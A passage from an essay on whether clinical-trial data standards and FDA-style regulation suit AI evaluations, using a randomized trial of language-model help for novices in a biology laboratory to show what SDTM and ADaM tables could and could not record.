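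Narayanan and colleagues doubt that substantial equivalence works well for AI. With a device, engineers can usually trace a risk to a known feature, such as an electric current above a certain strength, but nobody can reliably predict how a change in a model's training data will affect its behaviour. Two systems that seemed equivalent before release can also behave differently once people use them in different settings. A format can keep the results for different versions and settings separate, but it can't solve these problems.

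Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone other than the original developer can fine-tune a model or put it in a new scaffold, and that either change can alter its risks. A record therefore needs separate fields for the original developer and for whoever made the latest modification.

### Few agreed endpoints

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures, such as change in blood pressure. Drug regulators also usually know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, for which researchers have established measurements and statistics. They argue that people may not have imagined some of the possible harms of AI, let alone worked out how likely they are.

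Organisations use "uplift", a common word for an outcome, to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in people's performance from access to AI. The UK's AI institute has used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and then only for a change in performance between versions of a model.

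A record that gives only "uplift: 1.4" could mean that people with AI succeeded 1.4 times as often as people without it, or that a new model scored 1.4 times as high as the old one. The format needs separate fields for the two things compared, the ability the test is meant to measure, and the evidence that the test measures it.

Evaluators don't have to agree on the best definition of uplift. As with the versions of the PASI score, the data remain usable as long as each definition has its own name. A controlled vocabulary could list the different kinds of uplift.

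### Hazards and trade secrets

Clinical data are sensitive mainly because of the people they describe, and a statistician can usually analyze the data without knowing their names. But a reviewer of an AI evaluation question about making a pathogen has to read the hazardous content itself, so a format for these evaluations has to control access to each part of an item.

Trade secrets are a problem for both clinical trials and AI evaluations, but a drug company must show the regulator its data to get a product approved. Carpenter and Ezell observe that AI developers hesitate to share information about their models and have incentives to limit what they share. A standard format can mark the information developers leave out, but it can't make them disclose it.

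Some AI evaluations still need clinical privacy protections because they have human participants or include transcripts of conversations with real people, which can contain personal details.

### A trial that fits: novices in a biology laboratory

Clinical standards fit much better when the evaluation is a trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

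The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. The main outcome was success in the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | One-sided P value |
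|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, people who followed the protocol | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial provides little evidence about whether language models help people complete it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect, even if language models had doubled the odds of success.

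The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that people with language models would succeed 1.4 times as often on a typical task as people without them, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit or a moderate disadvantage. The estimate deserves less weight than a preregistered one because the researchers pooled the tasks after seeing the data.

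The ratio of success rates for the three core tasks together was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The Bayesian credible interval for a single new task also happens to end at 2.62. Readers could confuse the two if a file labeled each only as "95% interval".

### What SDTM and ADaM could hold

Hong and colleagues already used several clinical tools. They collected much of the data in REDCap, a program common in medical research, and followed CONSORT's 2025 guidelines. They also used ICH's framework for specifying exactly which effect a trial estimates, including how to treat people who drop out. Most of the data would fit CDISC's tables:

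| Data from the trial | Where they could go |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and assigned group | SDTM demographics |
| Attendance and withdrawals | SDTM visits and disposition |
| Cell counts, cell survival and DNA yield | SDTM findings, with new test codes |
| Surveys on effort and frustration | SDTM questionnaires |
| Forbidden use of AI by the internet group | SDTM protocol deviations |
| Success or failure on each task | ADaM Basic Data Structure |
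| Time until success | ADaM time-to-event table |

Separating measurements from analysis would be especially useful here. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in virus production from 100 billion to 20 billion copies per millilitre because participants had received small amounts of material. They made the change after the study but before they knew who was in which group. If a participant's sample contained 50 billion copies per millilitre, the SDTM row would contain that number under either rule, while the ADaM table would count it as a success under the new rule and a failure under the old one. Anyone who doubted the change could use the SDTM data to recalculate the result.

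Separate flags in ADaM for everyone and for people who followed the protocol would likewise let a reader reproduce both cell-culture results.

The table for protocol deviations would record AI use by the control group, a type of problem that drug trials rarely have. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people in the control group can use commercial AI tools after hours, whereas drug-trial participants can't usually buy the experimental drug. Search engines may also show them AI-generated answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices, but four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding these four changed none of the conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it.

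### What has no place there

SDTM and ADaM have no standard columns for much of what describes the models:

- which model and version produced each answer, since participants could switch between models or use several at once
- when each model became available
- whether the safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were on (they were off)
- the system prompt, sampling settings and tools in each chat service
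- the prompts, answers and uploaded images
- the number of tokens from each model

SDTM has a table for drug exposure, so a programmer could enter "GPT-5" as the drug and the number of tokens as the dose. But unlike milligrams of a drug, tokens vary in content, and 1,000 of them might contain a useful protocol or a wrong DNA sequence. In the trial, people who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture. CDISC's tables for medical devices could probably hold a model's name and version, but they were not designed for conversations.

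The missing dates matter because the treatment changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. To find out whether GPT-5 helped, an analyst would need the date and model for every conversation. The paper is also inconsistent about when GPT-5 became available, since 7 August was six weeks after the start but a figure caption places it in week 5.

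The logs are also incomplete, because Hong and colleagues could not export files from Claude. They report that 40 percent of the participants with language models never uploaded an image, but that figure would include anyone who uploaded images only to Claude. A log needs a field for data the evaluator could not capture.

It would probably be best to keep the participants' data in SDTM and ADaM and the conversations in a format such as Every Eval Ever. Both sets of files would need the same participant identifier and session number so that an analyst could check, for example, whether people who received wrong DNA sequences from a model were more likely to fail the cloning task.

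### For and against the clinical analogy

People who favour the analogy often value the information that drug regulation makes public. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that the FDA's role in producing information is particularly important for AI, because the leading AI companies have incentives not to be transparent. Its examples include the internal documents that drug companies must submit, which the FDA reformats for public release, and the agency's databases of adverse events and clinical trials.

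Others want to borrow methods from randomized trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering to propose 33 guidelines, on topics such as preregistration, fixed model versions and control participants who secretly use AI. It criticises CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, the extensions of medical trial checklists to AI, for assuming that the intervention stays the same. That criticism seems a little harsh, since by its own account CONSORT-AI covers algorithm versions and update policies. The 33 guidelines haven't yet gone through a systematic review or a pilot.

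The sharpest disagreement over methods is about statistical tests. The guidelines call for a P value below 0.005 to claim a new effect of AI. After a trial run with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies. It argues that regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer, so researchers should describe how AI changes what people do.

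The novice trial gives some support to both positions. The stricter threshold would be expensive. The sample a trial needs is proportional to (z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ depends on the threshold and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting a real effect. For a one-sided test with a 90 percent chance of detection, moving from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies the sample by

(2.576 + 1.282)² / (1.645 + 1.282)² = 1.74.

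Even under their optimistic assumptions, Hong and colleagues would have needed about 130 people in each group instead of 75. They learned more from describing people's progress than from the main test. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which the main test alone would not have shown. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because someone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones.

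Random assignment was still useful because it provided a comparison group. In cell culture, 69 percent of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, who worked without them. Without the second figure, the first might have been taken as proof that language models make beginners dangerous. The claim that nobody faces a go/no-go decision is also doubtful, since developers use safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model.

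Carpenter and Ezell make the most detailed case against copying the FDA. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to block the product. They argue that it works for drugs because regulators can identify the product, measure its risks and see that the company is testing it, and that all three are harder for AI. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement. A study they cite of drugs approved in 2008 found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. But Carpenter and Ezell don't consider approval regulation for AI impossible, and they expect better testing methods to help.

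Most of these objections concern the power to block a product, but a regulator could require complete records in a standard format without that power. The difficulty of identifying the product does affect formats, however. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they took the same molecule. Nobody can combine incident reports or test results for a model in this way unless each record includes the model's version.

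*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants often compared AI with drugs. The paper finds the comparison useful for showing that AI needs careful testing and monitoring after release. But it warns that an AI system can change through updates, retraining or its surroundings, so the intervention isn't necessarily fixed, though researchers can still measure its effects.

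Illis describes how organisations customise a clinical standard to suit local needs, making changes that each seem reasonable but together stop them from exchanging data easily. He says this has happened with every effort to standardise clinical data. If five AI laboratories each added their own columns for scaffolds and safeguards to SDTM, they would have five formats again. Evaluators who need columns that SDTM lacks should therefore agree on them before using them.
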